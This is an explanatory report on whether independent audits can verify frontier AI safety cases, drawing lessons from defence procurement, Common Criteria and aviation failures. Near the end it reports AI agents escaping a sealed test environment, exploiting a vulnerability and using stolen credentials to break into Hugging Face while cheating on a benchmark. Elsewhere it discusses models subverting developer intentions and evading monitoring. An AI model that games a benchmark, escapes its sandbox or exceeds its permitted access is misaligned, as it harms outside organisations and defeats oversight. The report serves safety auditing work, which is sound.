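# Can independent technical audits verify an AI developer's safety case before deployment?

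## Safety cases and what an audit must establish

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specified use and setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft for decades. Since 2024, developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to write them too, or at least to say they intend to. The developer makes the safety case, and an auditor, which is an outside body, checks the developer's claims against evidence and reports a conclusion others can rely on, ideally before the model is released to the public or a customer signs a contract for it.

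Some parts of a safety case are much harder to check than others. An auditor may need little more than the right files to confirm that a test took place on a given date. Deciding whether the test was hard enough requires expert judgement. When the developer has to decide on release, nobody has yet observed whether the model will behave with a large and inventive public as it did in testing.

### Where safety cases came from

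Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). After the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988, British regulations in 1992 required offshore oil and gas operators to submit a safety case for each installation. Carmakers, healthcare bodies and the managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted the method. Safety cases belong to a style of regulation in which the authority sets a goal and lets the operator argue how its own plant meets it. That freedom appealed to people working on AI, where any fixed list of tests quickly becomes outdated. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists flexibility among the main benefits, since developers can choose the methods that suit a particular system.

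In 2024, researchers published the first frameworks for AI safety cases, including *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made safety cases one of its research programmes. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have included the idea in their safety frameworks. Most of the early work was provisional. For instance, Anthropic published sketches of how a developer might argue that its model would not sabotage the company's own tests, and said that a full safety case would need far more detailed quantitative work.

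OpenAI took up the subject after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. That September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the results. OpenAI called the full safety case an "aspirational north star" and conceded that AI may not soon allow the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed. The guidelines include review of training data, sealed environments for the model to work in, tamper-proof records of what agents did, and live monitoring that can pause a run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi judged that the guidelines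 were well worth following but, even if fully carried out, would fall short of a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and leave out both public release and internal deployment (the developer's own use of a model, often before any release). Feakins and colleagues had criticized the opposite gap. Most AI safety cases they surveyed concentrate on the moment of deployment, while a traditional safety case covers the system from design to retirement. An airliner, they argue, is safe to fly because of engineering decisions its makers made throughout development, and the fact that test planes did not crash is only one part of the argument. An auditor who receives a safety case that concentrates on deployment has only the final tests to check.

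OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and from there to customers. The reviewers it names, a Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, are part of OpenAI's own organisation.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* lists four components of a safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Safety engineers tend to draw the same material as a tree. The top claim is the statement about safety that the document is meant to support. The sub-claims below it are narrower statements that would together make it believable. The evidence is at the bottom and consists of test results, records and analyses. The argument explains why each piece of evidence supports a given sub-claim, and why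 the sub-claims together support the top claim. The context applies to the whole tree and specifies the version of the system, its users, its tools and its setting.

The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. Feakins and colleagues found a published template for a cyber safety case in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning in between. A reader of such a case has to guess how the evidence is meant to support the claim.

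A fictional developer, Larkmoor, will serve as an example from here on. Larkmoor wants to sell access to a new model, and its top claim is that the model cannot carry out a multi-step network intrusion without expert help. It offers three pieces of evidence:

- 0 successes in 60 test runs, each of which set the model an intrusion task on a practice network;
- a report on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and further training that Larkmoor's engineers used to bring out the model's full ability;
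- 200 internal incident records, which describe occasions when staff or monitoring software flagged something the model did during the company's own use.

Larkmoor argues that a model lacks an ability if it fails when engineers push it to do its best and has not shown the ability in months of daily work. The argument applies to one named version of the model, which customers will use through Larkmoor's own service.

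Each step in a safety case's argument is open to defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt the step or its evidence.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails at intrusion tasks | 0 successes in 60 runs | The test software crashed in some runs, and Larkmoor counted those as failures |
| The tests brought out the model's full ability | Elicitation report | A customer could give the model better tools or more time than the engineers did |
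| Daily use has turned up nothing to the contrary | 200 incident records | Larkmoor picked the 200 from a larger file |

A defeater can weaken the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. If the software crashed in ten of the sixty runs, the model is no more dangerous than before, but Larkmoor has only fifty results. The developer can answer a defeater with new evidence, narrow the claim so that the defeater no longer applies, or acknowledge that it remains unanswered. Vague unease about AI is not a defeater, because nobody could say what would answer it.

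### What developers claim

Larkmoor's claim is an inability claim, meaning that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Clymer and colleagues list total inability to cause a catastrophe first among their four categories of argument, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* observes that developers' existing safety frameworks already use this reasoning implicitly. If the model cannot do the dangerous thing, nobody needs to trust that its filters work or that it will behave well. But the argument depends on whether the tests found the limit of the model's ability, and such claims soon stop holding as developers build more capable models.

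Once a model has the ability, the developer has to argue instead that safeguards prevent its misuse. These include training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, monitoring accounts, and limiting who may use the strongest features. Unlike an inability claim, this claim concerns the whole service around the model, so the evidence has to come from attempts to get past the safeguards as customers would meet them. Developers usually stack several safeguards so that the others can still prevent misuse if one fails. OpenAI describes the same layering for protection against unsafe actions by the model itself, and says that the Hugging Face incident showed why sealed environments alone were not enough. An auditor has to consider whether the safeguards fail independently, because two filters that fail on the same request protect little better than one.

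The hardest claim to support is that the model does not tend to act against its developer's intentions. The model may be able to do so and the safeguards may be imperfect, so the developer has to argue about what the model will do when it has the chance. Apollo Research, an outside evaluation organisation that OpenAI has let in to examine its models, recently tried to break this claim into parts that can be checked. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions, that strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring such behaviour out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. These claims depend on one another. For example, a log of internal use with no attempts in it is strong evidence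 only if the monitoring was likely to catch one.

A developer that changes the kind of claim its safety case makes needs new evidence. Suppose a later test shows that Larkmoor's model can break into a network. Larkmoor might still have a good safety case if its safeguards stop customers from using that ability, but the sixty failed runs would not support that case.

### Audits, evaluations, red teams and certificates

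*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from evaluation. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's stated figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An audit can include both. The paper defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give others assurance that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. Under the paper's definition, frontier AI audits also require deep and secure access to non-public information.

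A capability evaluation has a much narrower scope. It tests what a model can do when someone pushes it to do its best, as Larkmoor's sixty runs did. The result is a measurement under particular conditions, whoever takes it. An outside laboratory that repeated the sixty runs would have produced a useful second measurement, but it would not have examined the elicitation report, the incident records or the reasoning that connects them to the top claim. Government institutes already do useful work of this kind. Brundage and colleagues note that pre-deployment testing by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers then dealt with before release.

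In red-teaming, an invited team tries to make a system fail, either by persuading a model to do things it would normally refuse or by breaking out of a sealed environment. OpenAI now uses teams of its own strongest models to attempt the second. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists. If no attack succeeds, the system may still have weaknesses that a team with more time or skill would find. An auditor can use a red team's report as evidence, and will want to know how long the team had and what rules it worked under.

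Certification is a decision that a product or organisation meets a published standard. It gives buyers a yes or no answer, but it depends on having a standard worth meeting, which frontier AI still mostly lacks. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a checkbox exercise unless its quality stays high. A certificate could also be correct but irrelevant. If the standard required Larkmoor only to test for intrusion ability and document the tests, Larkmoor would pass even if the tests were poor.

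An audit conclusion is more qualified than a certificate, and much of its information is in the qualifications. Two auditors may both report that they found no material error, even though one read documents for a week and the other had months with the model and the staff. Brundage and colleagues propose graded assurance levels to make that difference visible.

### The three questions

An auditor of a safety case has to find out three things:

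1. whether the evidence is what the developer says it is;
2. whether the evidence supports the claim;
3. whether the claim is true of the system as deployed.

An auditor can largely establish from records whether the evidence is genuine. At Larkmoor the auditor would match the sixty results to sixty run logs, confirm that the runs used the version of the model named in the case, look for crashed runs among the failures, and trace the 200 incident records back to the system that produced them. This is much like what a financial auditor does with invoices. It requires access and patience more than new science, and it can expose carelessness as well as fraud.

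Even if every file is in order, the evidence may not support the claim. The elicitation report might truthfully show that the engineers gave the model one attempt at each task and a short time limit. The sixty failures would then describe the model only under those limits, but Larkmoor used the unqualified word "cannot". Sixty failures are also weaker evidence than they appear, because a model that succeeds on average once in every twenty independent attempts would still fail sixty times running in about 5 per cent of such trials (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between evidence and claim in a published case. Google DeepMind had labelled the support for one key premise as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers could find only a short paragraph of intuitive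 analogy. Checking that the paragraph was authentic would not have revealed this mismatch.

A safety case's claim can be false of the system people actually use, even when the evidence is genuine and the argument reasonable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a problem for a long time. When some of the company's staff used it, it failed in novel ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and added monitoring that follows a whole course of action before restoring limited use. An auditor could have correctly certified all the earlier results as accurate without finding these failures, because the tests did not include the conditions under which they appeared.

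Larkmoor could have the same problem. If its engineers stopped each run after a few hours, but the service on sale lets the model work for days and keep notes between sessions, the sixty results belong to a different system from the one customers will have. An auditor can catch this mismatch before release by comparing the tested configuration with the one on sale. But an auditor can't learn from comparing documents what uses customers will think of for the model, or what Larkmoor will change the month after release. Brundage and colleagues expect an accurate conclusion to become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding so that it lapses when one of them stops being true.

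## Pre-contract checks in other technical procurement

Governments have long bought complicated equipment from suppliers who know far more about it than they do, and have developed several ways to check a supplier's claims before signing a contract. An outside assessor can compare the supplier's security controls with a fixed list. A licensed laboratory can test a product against a written description of what it does. A law can require the seller to disclose facts that the buyer could not otherwise see. Each method depends on conditions that hold for firewalls or aircraft parts but may not hold for an AI model.

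Such checks sometimes fail. Official reports on two failures in aviation show in detail who knew what, and when. In Britain, reviewers signed off a military aircraft's safety case while many of the hazards were unresolved. In the United States, the regulator approved an airliner without learning everything the manufacturer knew about its flight-control software.

### Security assessments for defence contractors

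The Pentagon set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme to verify that its suppliers protect sensitive government information on their own computers. Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* describes three levels. At Level 1, which covers basic information about federal contracts, contractors assess themselves. Level 2 covers "controlled unclassified information", such as engineering drawings that are sensitive but not secret, and the Pentagon planned to have accredited private firms assess many of the contractors who hold it. At Level 3, the Pentagon's own assessment centre assesses the contractors.

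Level 2 rests on 110 security requirements from a published government standard. Assessors read documents, interview staff and test systems. One requirement is that administrators prove who they are with more than a password. To check it, the assessor reads the company's policy, asks the person who manages the accounts how it works in practice, and watches an administrator log in. Most requirements can be checked this way, and a second assessor would probably reach the same answer. A contractor that passes keeps its status through annual affirmations and a new assessment every three years, according to Brillient (2026), a company that announced its own certification in November.

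The Pentagon does not currently require the outside assessment. CMMC began in November 2025 with self-assessments. According to Morgan Lewis' *CMMC in Effect* (2026), contracting officers were to start requiring private assessments at Level 2 in a second phase from November 10, 2026, and government assessments at Level 3 a year later. The Pentagon suspended the second phase on July 13, 2026. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* now forbid programme managers to ask for either kind of assessment and direct contracting officers to remove the requirement from existing contracts. Contractors must still protect the information and assess themselves, and the government will conduct some assessments itself. In late October the Pentagon's task force outlined short- and medium-term steps for reform, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path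 forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The pause was still in force on November 18, when small contractors testified about it to a House subcommittee.

The Pentagon gave cost as its main reason. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* reports that suppliers had complained of bills in the hundreds of thousands of dollars and long waits for an assessor. The head of a five-person company told the subcommittee that he had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and make any repairs, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. The Pentagon cited official estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessor and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself. If the two groups are roughly comparable, about two-thirds of the cost remains without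 an outside assessor, so most of the money is spent on meeting and documenting the requirements. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* likewise attributes the halt partly to companies' difficulty in meeting standards that already bound them.

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, made a more basic criticism in September. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* quotes her as saying, "Compliance doesn't equal security." She argued that an assessment captures where a company stands on one day, and complained that CMMC did not address how to make a manufacturing line resilient. A company could meet all 110 requirements for its office network, and an intruder could still shut down its factory.

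Contractors can be penalized for inaccurate self-assessments. In November 2026 two related aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, the law against fraudulent claims for government money. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) explains that the Justice Department alleged the companies had submitted inaccurate assessments and had for long periods lacked a system security plan, the document that describes a contractor's systems and the controls on them. The government could bring these allegations without identifying a breach. But the alleged conduct lasted from January 2018 to October 2024, and an outside assessor who asked for the plan while it was missing would have found the gap immediately.

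Many contractors want the outside check even without the rule. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey in which 78.2 per cent of respondents either had a third-party Level 2 certificate or were still working towards certification. Only 23.3 per cent of prime contractors, which deal with the government directly, said they were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors. Redspin, which ran the survey, sells these assessments, so it has an interest in the result. Still, the figures suggest that private buyers may keep asking for independent verification after the government stops requiring it. Most buyers of AI also have no government requirement to rely on.

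### Common Criteria and the written target

A CMMC assessor examines a company, while the Common Criteria apply to a product, such as a firewall, smart card or operating system. North American and European governments drew up this international standard in the 1990s so that vendors would not need a separate evaluation in each country.

The vendor starts by writing a *security target*, which identifies the product's exact version and configuration, the threats it should resist, the assumptions about where and how customers will use it, and the security functions the vendor claims it has. Groups of buyers or governments often publish a *protection profile*, a standard set of requirements for one type of product, which makes it harder for a vendor to write a security target that is easy to meet.

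A licensed laboratory then examines the security target, since a contradictory or vague one would make the later work useless. Its evaluators read the design documents and trace each claimed function to the part of the product that performs it. They check how the vendor controls changes to the code, repeat a sample of the vendor's tests and add their own. Finally, they search for weaknesses and try to exploit them. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work before it issues a certificate.

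Certificates often carry an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7. A higher level means that the vendor supplied more evidence and the laboratory examined the product more deeply, though buyers can easily mistake it for a sign that the product is more secure. At the lowest level, the laboratory does little more than test the product's functions against their description, while the highest level requires mathematical analysis of the design. Vendors of two products at level 4 may make quite different claims about them.

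Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002. Its protection profile assumed that users were well managed and not hostile, and that attempts at intrusion would be accidental or casual. Many customers connected the software to the internet, where neither assumption held, and the Blaster worm infected large numbers of Windows machines the following summer. The laboratory had not made a mistake. The security target showed that the certificate did not cover that use, but few buyers read security targets.

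Larkmoor could adopt much of this process. In a document like a security target, it would have to state which version of the model it tested, which tools the model had, how long each run lasted and how skilled an attacker it assumed. The tracing step would not carry over. Engineers build a firewall's filter on purpose, so an evaluator can find it in the design and test it there. Larkmoor's main claim is that its model lacks an ability, and no component of a neural network is designed to ensure that. The evaluator would have to rely almost entirely on testing the model from the outside, which Common Criteria laboratories treat as only one part of the work.

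### Certified cost or pricing data

When the American government negotiates a large contract with a single supplier, officials have no rival bids to compare, so they cannot tell from the market whether the price is fair. The supplier also knows its own costs much better than they do. Since 1962, Congress has therefore required the supplier to disclose its cost data.

The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 3702* requires the suppliers it covers to submit their cost or pricing data and certify that, to the best of their knowledge and belief, the data are "accurate, complete, and current". The data include every fact that a prudent buyer or seller would reasonably expect to affect the negotiation significantly, including the facts behind a supplier's judgements but not the judgements themselves. For example, if a supplier estimates that a batch of parts will take 1,000 hours of labour, although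 the last batch took 700, it must disclose the 700 hours but need not certify that its estimate is right.

If the data turn out to be defective, the government can cut the price by the amount it overpaid and charge interest. A supplier that knowingly submitted defective data can also owe a penalty as large as the overpayment. The supplier cannot defend itself by arguing that the contracting officer should have noticed the defect. Government auditors may also examine the supplier's records after the award. DHS's *FAR Class Deviation 26-08* records that officials rewriting the federal purchasing rules have kept the price-reduction clause unchanged.

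An auditor can hardly establish that a set of records is complete by examining only what the supplier handed over. Checking Larkmoor's 200 incident records would show that they were genuine, but could not rule out another 300. Requiring Larkmoor to certify that the set was complete, with a penalty for knowing omissions, would discourage it from leaving records out. The certificate would still be Larkmoor's own statement, so its value would come from the penalty and from the auditor's right to inspect the system that produced the records.

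Congress has recently narrowed this duty. For contracts entered into after June 30, 2026, it applies only above $10 million, according to the current text in Counsel Stack's *10 U.S.C. § 3702*. The previous threshold was $2.5 million. Congress also exempted "nontraditional defense contractors", which Haynes Boone (2026) defines as companies that have not, in the past year, performed a contract subject to the full federal cost-accounting standards. A frontier AI company whose business is mostly commercial could well qualify. Contracting officers must still decide whether a price is reasonable and can ask for other data, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026), but the supplier does not certify those data in the same way.

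The Pentagon is also trying other ways to see suppliers' figures. Jamison (2026), in *Pentagon Memo Seeks Access to Contractor Financial Systems*, describes an August order to develop software that would give the Pentagon automated access to contractors' financial systems. A September memorandum directs officials to base audits on risk and to accept an independent public accountant's certification in place of a separate government review, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting*. Direct access would make the buyer less dependent on what the seller chooses to send, while the value of a certification depends on how much the accountant has seen.

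These rules apply to prices, not to evidence about safety. A buyer who wants the same duty for Larkmoor's test results would have to write it into the contract.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Reviewers had signed off the aircraft's safety case. The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

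BAE Systems, the company responsible for the Nimrod's design, wrote the aircraft's safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took place between 2001 and 2005, when this type of aircraft had already been flying for more than 30 years, and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for so long, and came to treat the safety case as paperwork. He called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*).

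The fire most probably began when fuel escaped during mid-air refuelling and touched an exposed part of a very hot air duct. BAE's engineers had already listed a fire at that duct as hazard H73 but had not properly assessed it. According to the extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", including H73. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE nevertheless gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the task properly and that they could sign it off.

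BAE therefore knew how much remained to be done but did not make this plain to its customer. The reviewers could still have found out, because BAE's reports contained the hazards and their status, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The reviewers should have caught the fault with an almost clerical check, by counting the hazards still marked open and refusing to sign until someone resolved them or explained why they could stay. Anyone who then asked what kept fuel away from the duct in H73 would have found no proper answer. The reviewers had a second chance in November 2004, when a duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought that incident should have been a "wake up call", and it gave them a specific reason to revisit the hazards involving hot air ducts.

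In *Nimrod Review*, a December 2009 statement, Haddon-Cave welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority and a new approach to safety cases. He had also argued for shorter documents that people who work with the aircraft could write and understand. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists his six principles, among them that a safety case should be succinct, "home-grown" and "document-lite". A long safety case can satisfy a procedure while making an unresolved hazard harder to find. Like the Nimrod team, AI developers may be tempted to treat a lack of serious incidents as proof of safety, in their case after months of internal use.

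### The 737 MAX certification

Unlike the Nimrod reviewers, who did not read the material they had, the reviewers of Boeing's 737 MAX lacked important information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the airliner in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people on board.

Both crashes involved software called MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added MCAS to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could repeatedly push the nose down while the aircraft was flying normally, and the pilots would have to recognise the problem and stop it.

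Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within seconds. In a simulator, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds and regarded the outcome as catastrophic. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) treats this episode as one of several warnings that Boeing failed to act on. Boeing "withheld crucial information" from the FAA, its customers and pilots, according to a passage quoted in Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Boeing also redesigned MCAS during development so that it could act at lower speeds and move the tail further. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers did not, and that Boeing had submitted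 no certification documents detailing it.

The FAA delegated part of its review to Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, who were supposed to act on the regulator's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. These employees understood the aircraft and had ready access to information about it, but the House committee's staff documented cases in which representatives failed to pass important safety information to the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists this "conflicted representation" among the report's five main factors, along with production pressure and a culture of concealment.

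A new safety assessment of the redesigned MCAS should have caught the fault. The FAA's engineers would have asked what happened if the one sensor gave a false reading, and would have tested this in a simulator with ordinary airline pilots who had been given no special warning. To do that, they needed to know how much control the software now had over the plane and to have the record of Boeing's own simulator test.

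The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it partisan, but that dispute hardly affects the lesson for an auditor. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations, and the staff took the two crashes of a compliant aircraft as evidence that the rules themselves were flawed. An auditor could read every certification document for such an aircraft, find each one in order, and still miss the fault.

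Something similar could happen at Larkmoor. Suppose an engineer's notes show that in several of the sixty runs, the model was one step from taking over the practice network when time ran out. The summary "0 successes in 60" would still be accurate. An auditor who received only that summary would have no reason to ask about the time limit, but one who could read the run logs and speak to the engineer without a manager present would probably ask about it early on.

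### The case for borrowing

Much of what an auditor has to check about an AI developer also applies to other companies. For example, somebody at Larkmoor can copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A CMMC assessor would know how to check whether the company restricts and records that access, using the same methods as at a maker of aircraft parts. The assessor would also know how to check who approved a test result and whether staff followed the company's procedure after an incident. Brundage and colleagues count information security among the four kinds of risk that an AI audit should cover, and want governments to write audit requirements into their purchasing.

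Companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, possible buyers and penetration testers (specialists hired to break into a system) under terms that limit how they use it, so trade secrets are not a convincing reason to refuse an audit. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI developers could accept similar arrangements, with only a few members of the audit team allowed to see the most sensitive items, on the company's premises.

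Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose Germany's technical inspection associations, the TÜVs, as a model. After a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Such inspections later spread to vehicles and medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie want AI to have similar institutions before its first disaster. They also cite Arthur Andersen as a warning, because the accounting firm earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its books. The same concern about who pays the auditor motivated a well-known experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

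The boiler example supports Koivula and Tlaie's argument about institutions better than it supports a claim about methods. They say a qualified technician could have spotted the fault in the brewery's boiler. But nobody who knew what to look for was inspecting it regularly. An inspector of a frontier model may arrive on time, with full access and no conflict of interest, and still not know which test would reveal the danger. Koivula and Tlaie accept that assessors would still need standards for how to test and how much evidence is enough.

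Even so, the Nimrod and 737 MAX failures strengthen the case for borrowing checks from other industries. Neither involved unknown science. An adviser on the Nimrod did not read the reports, and a test result from the 737 MAX's manufacturer did not reach the people who needed it. AI developers can fail in both ways, and the same remedies would work as well for them as for an aircraft maker: a list of unresolved doubts that somebody must close before sign-off, access to raw test records, and a penalty for omitting important information. An audit limited to these measures would leave the hardest questions about the model open, but it would catch some serious faults.

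The table sets the three procurement methods against the conditions they depend on.

| Precondition | CMMC | Common Criteria | Certified cost or pricing data | Does a frontier AI model meet it? | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable specification | Yes: 110 written requirements | Yes: the security target | Yes: a definition in law | In part. A developer can specify its security controls and a narrow claim, but nobody has a full specification of safe behaviour | Fully for security controls; partly for claims about the model |
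| Known failure modes | Mostly: common routes into a network | Mostly: familiar kinds of software flaw | Yes: false, missing or outdated figures | No. New abilities can bring failures that are on nobody's list | Not at all, if the auditor treats the list as complete; known failures are still worth testing |
| Fixed configuration | Roughly, with annual affirmations | Yes: one version in one set-up | Yes: the facts on the day the parties agree the price | In part. A developer can freeze the weights, but the tools, filters and instructions around them keep changing | Partly: a result holds for the named version and set-up |
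| Repeatable tests | Yes, for most requirements | Yes: the laboratory repeats a sample | Yes: auditors can recalculate from the records | In part. The same request can produce different answers, and a model may behave differently under test | Partly: auditors can compare rates over many runs, but a single run settles little |
| Duty to disclose | Yes, by contract, with liability for false claims | In part: without the vendor's documents there is no certificate | Yes, by law, with penalties | Only where an AI audit law or a contract term creates the duty | Fully for records once the duty exists; not at all without it |

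## Setting the scope, the assurance level and the auditor

Before an audit begins, somebody has to decide what it will cover, how confident the auditor must be in the conclusion, who will do the work and who will pay for it. The auditor and the developer usually settle these points by contract, and in AI the developer has most of the bargaining power. A poor choice can undermine even careful work. For example, if the contract names the wrong version of a model, the auditor's results may be accurate but useless to a buyer.

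### Model, system or company

An audit can cover the model (the trained network alone), the system (the model plus the instructions, filters, tools and monitoring around it), or the whole company, including models that the public never sees. The system seems the natural choice for Larkmoor, whose safety case concerns one model offered through one service, but Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should give most weight to the company. They use the term *abstraction error* for examining one part and drawing a conclusion about the whole, and they describe four ways to make it.

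Auditors may examine an unrepresentative system, because a developer usually has several models. These include research models, early versions for partners, versions adapted to particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Larkmoor could submit its best-behaved model while its own engineers used an unfiltered version every day. It would then be wrong to treat the auditor's report, though correct about the submitted model, as a verdict on Larkmoor. The simplest precaution is to ask for a list of every model in use before agreeing which ones to examine.

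OpenAI's recent agreement with METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, has a similarly narrow scope. According to thezvi, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date and will set its own priorities within that run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI called the scope less expansive than METR's published proposal. The largest run is a reasonable place to start, but a good result there would not cover the smaller runs.

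The next error is what Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift. The weights stay the same, but the developer changes what surrounds them, such as filters, memory, search tools or the rules for choosing which model handles a request. If Larkmoor let its model run code on a remote computer a week after the audit, the auditor's intrusion results would describe a product that no longer existed. The contract therefore has to specify the configuration and list the changes that would invalidate the auditor's conclusion, though detecting those changes is a separate job.

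Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe when combined. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat, yet do the same work when other software splits it into harmless-looking steps and sends them one at a time. Testing the model alone can also overstate the risk, because a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls. Larkmoor's auditor therefore needs to test the assembled service as well as testing the model and its filters separately.

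The remaining error concerns security boundaries. A company might protect its public service with strict logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring, but store the model's weights on a poorly guarded research computer. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have already had research secrets stolen. An auditor who tested only the public service would miss this weakness, but a security assessor of the kind the Pentagon uses would know where to look for it.

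To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models and systems. Hardware matters partly because unaccounted-for computing power may indicate an undisclosed training run. Governance records show who wrote a document and what pressure they were under, which helps an auditor decide how much to trust it.

A buyer with one question about one product may not need an audit of the whole company, but even a narrow claim can depend on evidence from elsewhere in it. Larkmoor's 200 incident records, for example, come from its staff's use of the model, and the staff may have had different tools and filters from customers. The auditor has to look inside the company to find out whether those records were produced with the same system that customers get.

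### The date in "before deployment"

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models in a closed environment on its own computers: GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a more capable research system, which it had not. Fortune (2026) reports that the models broke out, used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet, and entered Hugging Face's production systems with stolen credentials and further exploits. The models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic has disclosed that its Claude models also reached the internet from test environments it had meant to seal off, and got into outside organisations' real systems.

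OpenAI's research system took part in the attack on Hugging Face while no customer was using it. An audit finished the day before the system's public launch would have been "before deployment" in the ordinary sense, but it would have come after the attack.

The incident also illustrates how much the agents' behaviour depends on their configuration. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI found its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the production ChatGPT set-up. An auditor could therefore have tested the public product thoroughly, found little wrong, and learned little about what the same models would do in OpenAI's test environment.

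Larkmoor took a similar risk in gathering its own evidence that its model was harmless, because it told a model to break into a network in each of its sixty runs. If the practice network had an unnoticed internet connection, those runs could have caused harm.

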